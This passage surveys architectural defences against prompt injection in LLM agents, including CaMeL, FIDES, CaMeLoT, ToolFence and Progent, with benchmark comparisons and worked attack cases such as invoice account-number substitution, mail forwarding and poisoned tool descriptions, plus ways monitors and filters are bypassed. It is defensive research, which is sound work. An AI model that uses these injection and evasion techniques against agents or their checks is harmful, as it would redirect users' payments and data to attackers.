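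The dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models to keep untrusted text away from an agent's decisions. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary code stores the quarantined model's answers as named variables, so the privileged model can send a message to "the address in variable 1" without seeing the address.

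This protects the choice of actions but not the values passed into them. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a plan that looks for Bob's email address in a chat channel and then sends him a message. Anyone who can post in the channel can supply a different address. The plan would still run as written, but the message would go to the wrong person.

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design from 2025, closes this gap by tagging the values. Its privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and attaches two tags to each value, one recording its sources and one listing who may read it. These tags are called capabilities, though they describe data and don't grant permission to act. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the call and the tags on its arguments,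 then allows or denies the call.

For the request "pay the invoice Acme emailed me", a simplified plan might be:

```
email   = search_email("Acme invoice")
invoice = extract(email, fields=["amount", "account"])
send_payment(to=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

The system handles it like this:

1. The privileged model writes the three lines from the user's request and the tool descriptions. It hasn't read any mail.
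2. The interpreter runs the search and tags the email with its sender as the source and, for example, the sender and the user as permitted readers.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an amount and an account number in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter copies the email's tags to both values.
5. The policy for the payment tool checks the proposed call and its tags, and allows or denies the payment.

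In case A, the attack fails at step 3. The quarantined model reads the paragraph containing the request for the user's mail, but it has no tools and can't add a step to the plan. At worst, the paragraph makes it return a wrong amount or account number. If the user's request had involved sending mail, a policy could still have blocked the agent from sending private messages to anyone not permitted to read them.

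In case B, the plan is correct and only the account number is false, so the defence depends on the policy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes the default policy as rejecting any call whose arguments contain untrusted data. That blocks payments to the thief, but also to Acme, whose real account number would arrive by email too. A usable policy has to specify acceptable payees. It could, for instance, accept an amount from an email but require the account number to come from the user's contacts. The plan would then need another line to look up Acme, and the thief's number would never reach the payment tool. A thief could still inflate the amount, but the money would go to Acme.

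Case C depends on whether the designer trusts tool descriptions. CaMeL's privileged model has to know what the tools do, so a poisoned description can influence the plan before CaMeL's protections apply. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) tested CaMeL with the model Qwen3-max on MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions. Attacks succeeded 12.3% of the time, compared with 38.1% against an undefended agent. On AgentDojo, where the attacks arrive in tool results, none succeeded against CaMeL.

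Shi and colleagues point out that a poisoned tool description stays in an ordinary planner's context and can affect every step. CaMeL's planner usually writes its program once, which probably reduces the exposure, but an attack needs only one bad program to succeed.

### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL completes fewer tasks than an undefended agent, though estimates of the loss vary with the model and the tester. Tallam and Miller quote an early figure of 67% of AgentDojo's tasks completed. Li, Cao and Xiao measured 43.1% with Qwen3-max, compared with 66.3% for the same model undefended, but they were promoting a rival system and had little reason to tune CaMeL carefully.

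Nikolaou and colleagues tested their extension of CaMeL on all 97 tasks without attacks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. It completed 49. In another 22, neither CaMeL nor the extended version blocked the plan, but the plan didn't do what the user wanted. A stronger model would probably do better on these. In 17, both versions refused to run the plan because it broke a policy. Six of these 17 were among the 16 banking tasks, and none were travel tasks.

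CaMeL is also slow. Li, Cao and Xiao measured an average of 81.7 seconds per task on 200 AgentDojo cases, about 13 times the undefended agent's 6.3 seconds. They attribute the delay to repeated model calls for writing and running the code. Tallam and Miller suggest reusing plans for common requests and replacing the quarantined model with ordinary parsing code where the data has a fixed structure. They report that these changes cut time and token use by up to half in internal tests, but give no details.

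### FIDES

Microsoft researchers took a more flexible approach with FIDES, which keeps the ordinary agent loop and doesn't require a complete plan in advance. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. The integrity label records whether it is trusted, or more precisely who could have written it. The confidentiality label records who may read it. If the agent combines $x$ and $y$ into a new text $z$, then

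$$W(z)=W(x)\cup W(y),\qquad R(z)=R(x)\cap R(y),$$

where $W$ is the set of possible writers and $R$ the set of permitted readers. If Ann and Bob may read one document and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a summary of both.

Two policies use these labels. The first allows an action with consequences only if the call and its arguments come from trusted data. The second allows the agent to send information only to people who may read it. It wouldn't prevent an injection from influencing the agent, but it would limit the damage. In case A, the attacker's address isn't among the permitted readers of the user's mail, so the call to send the email would fail.

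Under the first policy, an ordinary agent becomes almost useless after opening one email, because the email makes its whole context untrusted. FIDES avoids this by putting untrusted fields into variables that the planning model can pass to tools without reading. The planning model can also query a quarantined model about a variable or read the variable itself, but reading it makes the context untrusted and restricts what the agent can do afterwards.

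FIDES can also limit how much information from an untrusted text reaches the planner. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice from $k$ options carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits. To decide whether to create a calendar event, the planner only needs to know whether an email requests a meeting. An attacker can make that yes-or-no answer wrong but can't use it to deliver a new instruction. The same idea could help with invoices, since a quarantined model that had to pick a payee from the user's contacts couldn't return a stranger's account number.

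The table shows how often agents running on GPT-4o completed AgentDojo's tasks without any attack. The last column gives the share of tasks that Costa and colleagues class as data dependent, meaning the right actions depend on what the agent reads.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies | Data-dependent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
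| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Policies made the ordinary agent much less useful everywhere except travel, where the tools may run in an untrusted context if they reveal nothing confidential. FIDES recovered part of the loss. It did badly in travel mainly because GPT-4o handled the variables poorly, and replacing GPT-4o with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 raised its score there from 41% to 68%. Many of the banking failures were intended, because the task was to read a file and follow its instructions.

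With the policies on, no genuine attack succeeded against either agent. Without them, 152 succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, so hiding text in variables helps but doesn't provide the guarantee. However, the policies in these tests didn't check tool arguments, so they would presumably have let through the false account number in case B. AgentDojo has no attack of that kind. Costa and colleagues also assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so their defence doesn't cover case C.

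### Six patterns and what they give up

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models. They recommend building agents for narrower jobs and describe six ways to restrict them.

| Pattern | How it works | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Using anything it finds, such as the amount on an invoice |
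| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading untrusted data | Changing its plan after reading the data |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a narrow answer, such as yes or no | Detailed answers and free comparison between documents |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text | Planning on the basis of what the text says |
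| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program before reading untrusted data | Any step that the program didn't anticipate |
| Context minimisation | The program deletes text, such as the user's prompt, once it has served its purpose | Referring back to the deleted text |

CaMeL is an example of the code-then-execute pattern. Context minimisation mainly protects against malicious text in the user's own prompt, so it matters less for tool-level attacks.

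The map-reduce pattern limits an attacker by restricting what the model reading each file can output. Suppose an agent must find this month's invoices in a folder and email them to the accounts department. If one model reads everything, instructions in a malicious file could make it send other files to the attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still get a malicious file misclassified as an invoice and emailed to accounts, but they could also get a file sent there by submitting a real invoice.

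The safer patterns let the agent do less. An action selector is immune to instructions in tool results because it never reads those results, but this also means it can't read an invoice in order to pay it. A plan-then-execute agent can pay the invoice, but an attacker can still influence the arguments of the payment call.

### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL applies its policies during the task, so it may call several tools before a policy blocks the last step. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the program before it runs. It turns the program into a finite-state machine, a diagram of every point the program can reach and every step between them. A model checker, a standard tool for verifying hardware and software, then tests whether any path through the diagram breaks a rule.

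The rules use temporal logic, which describes what must hold over time. For the invoice agent, one could be

$$\mathbf{AG}\,(\textit{pay}\Rightarrow\textit{payee trusted}).$$

$\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every path", so the program must never reach a payment to an untrusted payee. The three-line plan above breaks this rule because the account number comes from an email. The model checker returns the path that leads to the violation, and CaMeLoT uses it to prompt the privileged model for a better plan, which might take the account number from the contacts.

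CaMeLoT could check 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies for AgentDojo this way. The other six depend on facts available only during the task, such as who can read a shared file, so CaMeL still has to check them at run time. CaMeLoT treats anything doubtful as untrusted, which can block safe plans.

Temporal rules can also cover the order of steps and whether a task is finished. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven such rules for an agent that handles security alerts, such as getting approval before isolating a computer and never leaving an incident ticket open. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans designed to break a rule, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the result shows that CaMeLoT can express a wider range of rules, not that it protects better against injection. In some of their later tests, the unsafe plan came from the user,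 a hurried analyst who told the agent to skip the approval.

Checking the plan doesn't resolve case C. CaMeLoT counts any value written directly into the plan as trusted. That makes sense if the planner has read only trusted text, but a planner that has read a poisoned description could copy the attacker's account number into the plan, where it would count as trusted.

### ToolFence and attacker-chosen arguments

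ToolFence focuses on attacks that use the right tool with the wrong argument. Before the task begins, an LLM reads the user's request and a reviewed list of tools, then drafts permissions. Each permission names a tool, limits how many times the agent may use it, and sets a rule for each sensitive argument. A rule might require the argument to match a value in the user's request, or to come from a particular field in a named tool's result. A monitor that doesn't use an LLM then checks every call.

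For example, a user asks the agent to pay £100 to the recipient named in a bill. A message from another source contains an instruction to use a different account. The tool and the amount are as expected, so a list of permitted tools would let the payment through. ToolFence blocks it because the account number didn't come from the bill. It would also block a second identical payment, because the permission allows only one.

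If the agent needs a step that the draft omitted, a separate LLM can review the request and add a permission. This makes the system more flexible but again relies on a model that might make a mistake.

An ablation on Llama 3.3 70B measured the effect of removing parts of the system. The attacks included instructions planted in tool results and in the agent's memory. With the complete system, attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time and the agent completed 44.3% of users' tasks under attack. Without the checks on arguments, attacks succeeded 24.0% of the time. Without the option to add permissions, attacks were no more successful than against the complete system, but the agent completed only 35.8% of tasks.

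On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to zero, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. Tasks took about 1.6 times as long. The attacks came from six standard templates, so these results don't measure how well ToolFence would resist an attacker who had studied it.

Poisoned tool descriptions succeeded 6.1% of the time. The LLM that drafts the permissions can't read third-party descriptions, although the agent can, so a poisoned description shouldn't be able to create a permission. The attacks that succeeded may have got through the review of extra permissions, but Li, Cao and Xiao don't trace them. On AgentLAB, a benchmark that spreads each attack over many records in a long task, the attack success rate was 29.4%, down from 76.3%. On this benchmark, the attacker can make a harmful step look necessary for the task, and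 the reviewing LLM sometimes approves it.

### Someone has to write the policies

All these systems depend on rules that take work to write. CaMeL needed 28 policies for AgentDojo's four small environments, and Tallam and Miller expect that a large company with hundreds of tools would end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) consider designs like CaMeL immune to reworded attacks as long as the policies are correct, so a mistake in a policy can undo the protection.

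The work of writing policies can be shared, though. Costa and colleagues used three general policies for all of AgentDojo, and Tallam and Miller recommend standard policy languages with reusable modules. An LLM can also draft rules for each task, as in ToolFence. CaMeLoT has an optional step in which an LLM proposes requirements from a fixed vocabulary and ordinary code translates them into logic. With this step, CaMeLoT identified exactly the right set of required changes, such as sending a message or making a payment, for 85 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks.

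Twelve errors in 97 would be far too many for a bank. But the LLM drafts the rules beforehand, so an attacker can't cause these errors by rewording an email, the way they can with a filter. A person can also review a few dozen policies, but not every email an attacker might send.

Someone also has to assign the labels, which is easy for a value the user typed and harder for a shared document with many authors. Mail servers can often authenticate a sender's address, which shows which domain sent a message but not whether its contents are true. Costa and colleagues mention that a system could upgrade a document to trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it. This would allow more tasks, but the guarantee would then be only as reliable as the classifier.

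### Tasks that can't be planned in advance

A plan written before the agent reads anything can't include steps that only become necessary later. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 60 tasks, averaging about seven steps each, all of which require the agent to change its plan as it works and follow at least one helpful instruction from an outside source. For example, a website might ask the user to log in and enter a one-time code that it has just emailed.

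CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four models reported in the main results, and no attacks succeeded. Undefended GPT-4o completed 53.3% of the tasks and carried out 37.8% of the attacks. With DRIFT, a defence that makes an initial plan but can revise it, GPT-4o completed 30.0% of the tasks.

The zero largely reflects the benchmark's design, since every task is of a kind that CaMeL can't plan. It is less clear how often such tasks arise in practice. Li, Wen and colleagues count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as needing a changed plan, while Costa and colleagues' percentages imply that about 20 are data dependent. The two teams use different definitions, and neither count is much evidence of what people ask real agents to do.

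Ma and colleagues offer a useful distinction between three kinds of request:

- A fully specified request gives the action and all its details, such as changing the user's address to a stated one.
- A request with open parameters gives the action but leaves some details to outside text. "Pay the bill in this file" is one, and so is the invoice request.
- A request with an open action leaves even the choice of action to outside text, such as "do all the tasks on my to-do list".

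CaMeL can plan the first two kinds of request. In the third, the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a text, such as a list. If an attacker can add an item to the list, the user's request gives the agent no reason to treat that item differently from the others. A monitor can then only limit which actions any item may cause.

Designers can make some of these tasks possible by giving the text limited influence over what the agent does. CaMeL's programs can include conditions and loops, so a plan can cover alternatives that the model foresees. FIDES can have a quarantined model choose from a short list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, forwarding an email or sending an out-of-office reply. An attacker may influence the choice but can't add an action to the list. ToolFence can approve unforeseen steps, at the risk that its reviewing model makes a mistake. None of these would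 let an agent safely follow arbitrary instructions from a stranger, and it is hard to see how any design could.

### Asking the user

When a policy can't decide, the system can request the user's approval, but people who see too many requests stop reading them. Tallam and Miller propose three tiers that would let a monitor interrupt the user less often. The agent could read public or open data after a basic check. It would need a quick confirmation to change the user's own files on the basis of untrusted data, and stronger approval to make a payment or send an email. The scheme would still interrupt someone who pays many invoices.

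A system that tracks sources can also give the user more useful information when it asks them a question. In case B, CaMeL's tags would let the program warn the user that the number came from an email and doesn't match the one in their contacts, which would give them a reason to phone Acme. None of these studies tested whether people would still act on such a warning after seeing it many times.

### False content in a permitted action

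Even a correct policy lets some false information through. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that must email today's schedule to the user's boss. An attacker who controls a calendar entry can't change the recipient or add another action, but can change what the email says. A malicious email could likewise make a quarantined model return an empty or misleading summary.

A stricter policy could require the text of a message to be trusted too, but then the agent couldn't send summaries of outside material. Accepting the risk is often reasonable, because a misleading summary usually does less harm than a stolen mailbox. But the summary may lead a person to do what the agent isn't allowed to do. Tallam and Miller give the example of a document that contains an instruction to forward a file to an outside address. CaMeL wouldn't let the document trigger that action, but the instruction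 might appear in the summary, and the user might follow it.

ToolFence has the same limit with payments. In a separate test of its permission checks, with every check on, it accepted 5 of 285 unauthorised actions. All five came from one banking task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a new landlord. The number came from an approved source, so a record of its origin could not show that it was false. Case B has the same problem if the policy allows payment to whatever account Acme's invoice contains.

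Information can also leak without any forbidden transfer. If a program requests a web page once for each unit of a secret number, whoever runs the website can learn the number by counting the requests. FIDES guarantees only that confidential data doesn't flow directly to the wrong place. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee that would cover such indirect leaks, but it would have stopped the agent from doing almost anything publicly visible after reading something private.

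### Use in products

Commercial agents already have coarse restrictions of this kind. Claude Code's security boundary, for example, consists of operating-system isolation and network limits. These control which files and websites the agent can reach, but they don't track where a piece of data, such as an account number, came from.

CaMeL, FIDES, CaMeLoT and ToolFence make finer distinctions, but they are research systems, and the published evidence for them comes from benchmarks. The best-known related industrial tool that Nikolaou and colleagues identify is a feature of Amazon Bedrock's guardrails that uses formal logic to check a model's output. Amazon has also added support for temporal policies through a project called Dogwood, but Nikolaou and colleagues couldn't establish how the guardrails use these policies.

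## The three kinds of defence compared on the same tests

Most defences come with their own tests, so their scores are hard to compare. A few studies have tested filtering, training and architectural defences under the same conditions, and their results can be used to check the architectural explanations. If those explanations are right, a defence that relies on a model's judgement should work much better on some models than on others. A defence enforced by ordinary code should block the same actions whichever model it protects, and the attacks that get past it should use actions its rules allow, like the payment in case B. It should also reduce task completion more on tasks where the agent's next step has to depend on outside text.

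### Nine defences on three benchmarks

In November 2025, Ji and colleagues sorted published defences into six technical paradigms:

- Detection inspects tool results or tool calls for signs of injection.
- Prompt engineering changes the structure or wording of what the model reads.
- Fine-tuning trains the model to resist.
- System design rebuilds the agent, for example so that it plans before it reads untrusted text.
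- Runtime checking examines each proposed tool call, usually with another LLM.
- Policy enforcing compares each call with fixed rules.

Detection, prompt engineering and runtime checking are forms of filtering. Fine-tuning is training, and system design and policy enforcing are architectural.

The comparison covers nine defences, tested on AgentDojo, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench (ASB). ASB's 2,040 cases include attackers' tools that resemble legitimate ones. All the defences ran on GPT-4o except Meta SecAlign, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The table leaves out InjecAgent, where attacks on undefended GPT-4o succeeded only 2.66% of the time. It also leaves out ACE, which writes a program before it acts, because ACE couldn't run AgentDojo's multi-step tasks. The last three columns show AgentDojo results without attacks.

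| Defence | Paradigm | Attack success, AgentDojo | Attack success, ASB | Tasks completed | Tokens per task | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4o) | – | 15.62% | 31.04% | 80.4% | 8,000 | 5.0 |
| LlamaFirewall | Detection | 1.74% | 13.75% | 77.3% | 16,400 | 14.0 |
| Tool Filter | Prompt engineering | 2.39% | 6.35% | 70.1% | 5,300 | 4.3 |
| Task Shield | Runtime checking | 0.94% | 0.32% | 83.5% | 501,300 | 17.2 |
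| MELON | Runtime checking | 0.24% | 4.12% | 72.1% | 53,300 | 13.8 |
| IsolateGPT | System design | 0.52% | 0% | 37.1% | 4,400 | 13.4 |
| CaMeL | System design | 1.21% | 7.15% | 59.8% | 5,100 | 17.3 |
| Progent, hand-written rules | Policy enforcing | 0% | 0% | 72.2% | 8,300 | 4.0 |
| Progent, LLM-written rules | Policy enforcing | 2.72% | 6.30% | 77.3% | 9,200 | 16.4 |
| None (Llama 3.1 8B) | – | 6.04% | 60.56% | 28.9% | 24,900 | 28.0 |
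| Meta SecAlign | Fine-tuning | 2.74% | 17.52% | 29.9% | 23,300 | 28.5 |

Ji and colleagues conclude that policy enforcing and system design give the best security, followed by runtime checking. On both benchmarks, however, fewer attacks succeeded against Task Shield, which relies on LLMs to judge each step, than against CaMeL. The researchers had switched off every part of CaMeL that needs manual configuration, so they were mostly testing the benefit of planning first, without the policies that check where an argument came from.

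Progent gives a cleaner comparison of hand-written and LLM-written rules, since ordinary code enforces both. It let no attacks through with the hand-written rules, and 6.30% of the attacks on ASB with the LLM-written ones. The hand-written rules drew on a lot of prior knowledge about the tasks, so their perfect score is weak evidence of how well a company's first attempt at a policy would do.

The drawbacks vary as much within each kind of defence as between them. IsolateGPT, which plans first and runs each tool in isolation, completed fewer than half as many tasks as undefended GPT-4o. Task Shield completed slightly more than undefended GPT-4o but used about 62 times as many tokens. It raised false alarms in 75% of ordinary workspace tasks, but these did little harm because Task Shield prompts the agent to correct its action instead of stopping the task. Progent's hand-written rules added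 no delay.

### Six causes of failure

Two of the researchers read the logs of successful attacks and traced them to six root causes.

| Root cause | Kind of defence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imprecise control over which tool runs | Filtering and architectural | ACE chose an attacker's market-analysis tool instead of the real source of market data |
| Imprecise control over a tool's arguments | Architectural | IsolateGPT planned a refund to a friend, and an attacker changed the recipient |
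| Incomplete isolation of untrusted text | Architectural | An error message carried part of a restaurant review to CaMeL's planner |
| Judgement errors by a checking LLM | Filtering | LlamaFirewall decided that opening an account might help the agent compare investments |
| Gaps in the policy | Architectural | Progent's LLM-written rules limited which file the agent could read but not whom it could pay |
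| Poor generalisation after fine-tuning | Training | Meta SecAlign did badly on tool results, perhaps because it had trained mainly on documents |

Four of the six causes affect architectural defences, so even systems described as "secure by design" need testing. The isolation failure occurred in CaMeL, whose planner isn't supposed to read untrusted text at all. When the planner's program crashed, the system returned the error message so that the planner could fix the program, and the message included text from the attacker. A developer can prevent this by withholding the quoted text, although this makes the program harder to debug. The flaw was in how the architecture was implemented, so it doesn't show that isolation is useless.

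The failures over arguments and policies are closer to what the authority explanation predicts. In one, a user asked CaMeL to adjust a rent payment according to the landlord's notice. The quarantined model returned the attacker's account number, and the payment went to that account. The gap in Progent's rules appeared when a user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, which is almost the same as the invoice request. In both cases the user wanted a payment made, but no rule specified who should receive it.

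Ji and colleagues then designed three adaptive attacks. The first exploits imprecise control over tools and their arguments. It raised attack success rates against four defences two- to fourfold, though none rose above 3.4%. Part of that increase may come from the scoring, because an LLM scored this attack while AgentDojo's code scored the ordinary ones. The second targets judgement errors and raised the success rate from 2.07% to 5.37% against Task Shield and from 0.95% to 4.53% against MELON. The third exploits incomplete isolation and defeated IsolateGPT in a single demonstration.

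These rates are a lower bound because the researchers barely optimised their attacks. Nasr and colleagues beat MELON far more often with their search. Yin and colleagues found that no defence they tested both resisted their trained attacker and stayed highly useful.

Architectural defences have faced far less of this pressure. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports one small trial of Progent with the model Qwen2.5-7B. Standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An adaptive attack, meant to mislead the LLM that updates Progent's rules, succeeded only 2.6% of the time. That result may overstate Progent's protection, because disguising the attack as routine probably also made the agent less likely to act on it. The trial did not include the obvious next attack, which is to pursue the attacker's goal using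 only permitted actions. The agent completed 26% of users' tasks under the adaptive attack, compared with 45% under the standard attack without Progent.

### Counting attempts and actions separately

If an agent does nothing harmful, the model may have ignored the attacker, or it may have obeyed and something else may have blocked the action. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, recorded these two cases separately. They built 13 tasks with 12 simulated tools and wrote four reference monitors of increasing strictness. To compare the monitors directly, they gave each one 33 variants of forbidden actions, many with disguised arguments.

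| Monitor | Variants admitted, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 27 |
| Simple checks on arguments | 18 |
| Hardened checks on arguments | 6 |
| Permissions limited to the task, plus a rule on confidential data | 1 |

All four are architectural defences in the sense that ordinary code makes the decision, but the weakest lets most of the attacks through. We can therefore infer little about an agent's security from the label "architectural" alone.

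The researchers then ran real agents on two open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 156 attack episodes for each pairing of defence and model. In the next table, "proposed" means the model emitted the attacker's call, and "executed" means the attacker got the intended effect.

| Defence | 1.5B: proposed | 1.5B: executed | 1.5B: ordinary tasks completed | 7B: proposed | 7B: executed | 7B: ordinary tasks completed |
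|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 50% | 86% | 86% | 99% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 65% | 59% | 55% | 55% | 100% |
| Warning and spotlighting | 47% | 42% | 54% | 42% | 40% | 100% |
| Spotlighting and a detector | 12% | 10% | 37% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Hardened argument checks | 67% | 9% | 68% | 81% | 22% | 95% |
| Task-bound monitor | 64% | 1.3% | 71% | 84% | 7.7% | 99% |
| Task-bound monitor, spotlighting and a detector | 12% | 0% | 44% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

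With the task-bound monitor, the models proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of episodes, about as often as with no defence, but the monitor refused nearly all of these calls. The filters' effect depended on the model, as the explanations predict. The same warning had no measurable effect on the small model but made the larger model follow the attacker's instructions about a third less often.

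The monitor had the same gap with both models. It let through two attacks on the small model and 12 on the larger one, and all 14 came from one task, in which the agent was allowed to write a status report and the attacker wanted it to contain a false pressure reading. With 156 episodes spread over 13 tasks, each task had 12 attempts, so the larger model falsified the report every time. The monitor's results differed between the models because the larger one followed the attacker's instruction more reliably.

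A detector can cover a gap like this because it scans the text containing the request for the falsehood. With spotlighting and a detector, no attack succeeded on the larger model, a better result than the monitor's. This is evidence against the view that filters are always the weaker choice. But nobody revised the attacks to get past the detector, and zero successes in 156 episodes is also compatible with a true success rate of about 2%.

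The researchers estimated an attacker's chance of success if the attacker chose the best of their attack types and tried ten times. On the small model, it was 38% against spotlighting and a detector, and 8% against the monitor. On the larger model, it was 0% and 8%, respectively.

The monitor had an unfair advantage because its list of permitted actions was the same list the researchers used to decide whether an attack had succeeded. It could therefore hardly fail except through false content, whereas a company's policy would have gaps of the kind that affected Progent. The monitor also helped the small model with ordinary work, raising its completion rate from 50% to 71%. Without a monitor, that model took unauthorised actions in 40% of episodes with no attacker, and the monitor blocked these mistakes.

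#### What the simulations add

Aljumaily and colleagues also report that a persistent attacker beats every combination of filters 100% of the time, but that figure comes from a simulation, not tests on real models. The simulation assumes that filters get weaker with each attempt, which the larger model's results contradict for spotlighting with a detector. It also ranks the attacks on a single scale of strength, but in tests on the small model, one type of attack succeeded 50% of the time and a supposedly stronger one only 4%. All the study's results on human approval are simulated as well.

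One simulated result depends less on these assumptions. If an attacker controls the model completely and tries every variant, filters that rely on the model following instructions offer no protection. The strictest monitor still lets something through in three of the 13 tasks, but nothing that the researchers rated as severe.

### Results that favour training

*INFUSE* contains the strongest evidence against architectural defences. Its agents have a single tool, the command line, which they use for everything from reading files to contacting websites. *INFUSE* adapted Progent and the central idea of CaMeL to check shell commands, then tested both on five models. In nine of the ten comparisons, the change in attack success was too small to distinguish from chance. In the tenth, Progent raised the attack success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 6.5% to 27.1%. Meta SecAlign did much better, reducing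 attack success from 25.8% to 11.5% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 29.6% to 7.8% on a 70-billion-parameter one.

The scoring may explain part of this. An LLM judge read each agent's reasoning as well as its actions, and counted the agent as compromised if it adopted the attacker's goal. This would favour training that prevented the attempt over a monitor that blocked the resulting command, which might get no credit. The scoring can't easily explain why Sonnet 4.6 did worse with Progent.

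The agent's design probably matters too. A rule about payments is easy to write if every payment goes through a payment tool, but a shell command can do almost anything, so the monitor has to predict what each command would do. The researchers limit their conclusion to their own adaptations because they didn't test the original systems. Even so, the problem affects one of the most common uses of agents, since coding agents work largely through a command line.

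Training also did well on AgentDyn, Li and colleagues' benchmark of tasks that CaMeL can't plan. With no defence, GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded 38% of the time. Protect AI's detector stopped nearly all the attacks but also stopped every task. Completion fell to 10% with PIGuard and 7% with Progent. With Meta's PromptGuard 2, GPT-4o completed 60% of the tasks, but attacks still succeeded 27% of the time.

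The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign completed 55% of the tasks with a 9% attack success rate, the best balance of the ten defences. This result doesn't isolate the effect of training against injection. The ordinary Llama model of that size completed only 10% of the tasks, so the fine-tuned version must also have been better at using tools. SecAlign's attack success rate here was more than four times its rate on AgentDojo, and Nasr and colleagues had already broken the defence with adaptive attacks.

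These results fit the prediction about lost work. Unlike a plan fixed in advance, a trained model can tell many helpful instructions from harmful ones, but it sometimes makes mistakes.

### The three kinds side by side

The table's ranges for completed work come from Ji and colleagues and from Li and colleagues. An agent can mostly plan the tasks in the first study in advance, but not those in the second. Tool Filter counts as filtering here, although Li and colleagues class it as an architectural defence.

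| | Filtering | Training | Architectural |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it guarantees | Nothing, if a model makes the judgement | Nothing | Forbidden actions don't run, whatever the model decides |
| What it assumes | Attacks look different from ordinary text and actions | The model can recognise attacks unlike those in its training | The rules are complete, the record of sources is right and the code has no bugs |
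| Tasks completed, Ji and colleagues | 70% to 84%, against 80% undefended | 30%, against 29% undefended | 37% to 77%, against 80% undefended |
| Tasks completed, Li and colleagues | 0% to 63%, against 53% undefended | 55%, against 10% undefended | 0% to 30%, against 53% undefended |
| Typical failure | An attack that reads like routine business, or a false alarm | A new kind of attack | A false value in a permitted action, or a task that needs an unplanned step |
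| Case A: request to forward mail | Often stops it, but adaptive attackers get through | The newest models usually resist it, but adaptive attackers sometimes get through | Stops it, if the rules limit who may receive mail |
| Case B: false account number | Misses it | Misses it, unless the model has learned to check the payee | Stops it only if the account number must come from a trusted source |
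| Case C: poisoned tool description | Filters on tool results miss it, but a check on tool calls may catch it | Uncertain, since most training covers only tool results | Stops it only if the rules forbid the extra step and don't depend on the description |

The filters' false alarm rates also depend on the kind of text they scan. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested released detectors on the structured output that tools return. At their default settings, the detectors flagged about a fifth of harmless outputs. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message confirming that a password had changed.

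### What combining them adds

Combining defences can help because they fail in different ways. If a filter misses 10% of attacks and the model follows 5% without the filter, only 0.5% should succeed against both, provided the failures are independent. The actual rate may be higher because an attacker will look for text that gets past both.

A monitor and a filter make a better pair than two filters, because the monitor doesn't depend on the attack's wording. In Aljumaily and colleagues' real runs, adding spotlighting and a detector to the task-bound monitor reduced successful attacks to zero on both models. The detector caught the falsified report, which the monitor could not have blocked. The additions didn't reduce the larger model's completion of ordinary tasks, but they lowered the small model's from 71% with the monitor alone to 44%.

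Adding more defences can leave an agent unable to complete most ordinary tasks. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 65 arrangements of one to four defences on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The undefended agent completed 80% of ordinary tasks, and attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time. Combining delimiters with Tool Filter reduced attack success to 0.4%, and the agent still completed 77.5% of tasks. A stack of four defences stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 5% of tasks (two of 40).

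The researchers traced 30 of that stack's 38 failures to interactions between its parts. In a related pairing, spotlighting added its marker to a file's ID number, so the file tool couldn't find the file. Another filter sometimes deleted evidence that a later check needed to approve an action. Keeping a record of where the cleaned text came from raised the four-defence stack's completion rate from 5% to 35%, still with no successful attacks. So a good part of the failures came from faulty connections that engineers can repair.

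The extra layers didn't add much security either. When Chen and colleagues tailored attacks to each complete stack, 8% succeeded against the four defences and 8% against the simple pair. An automated search with five attempts per task also found at least one way past both. Both stacks consisted of filters, so these results don't show how well a filter would work in front of a monitor with well-written rules.

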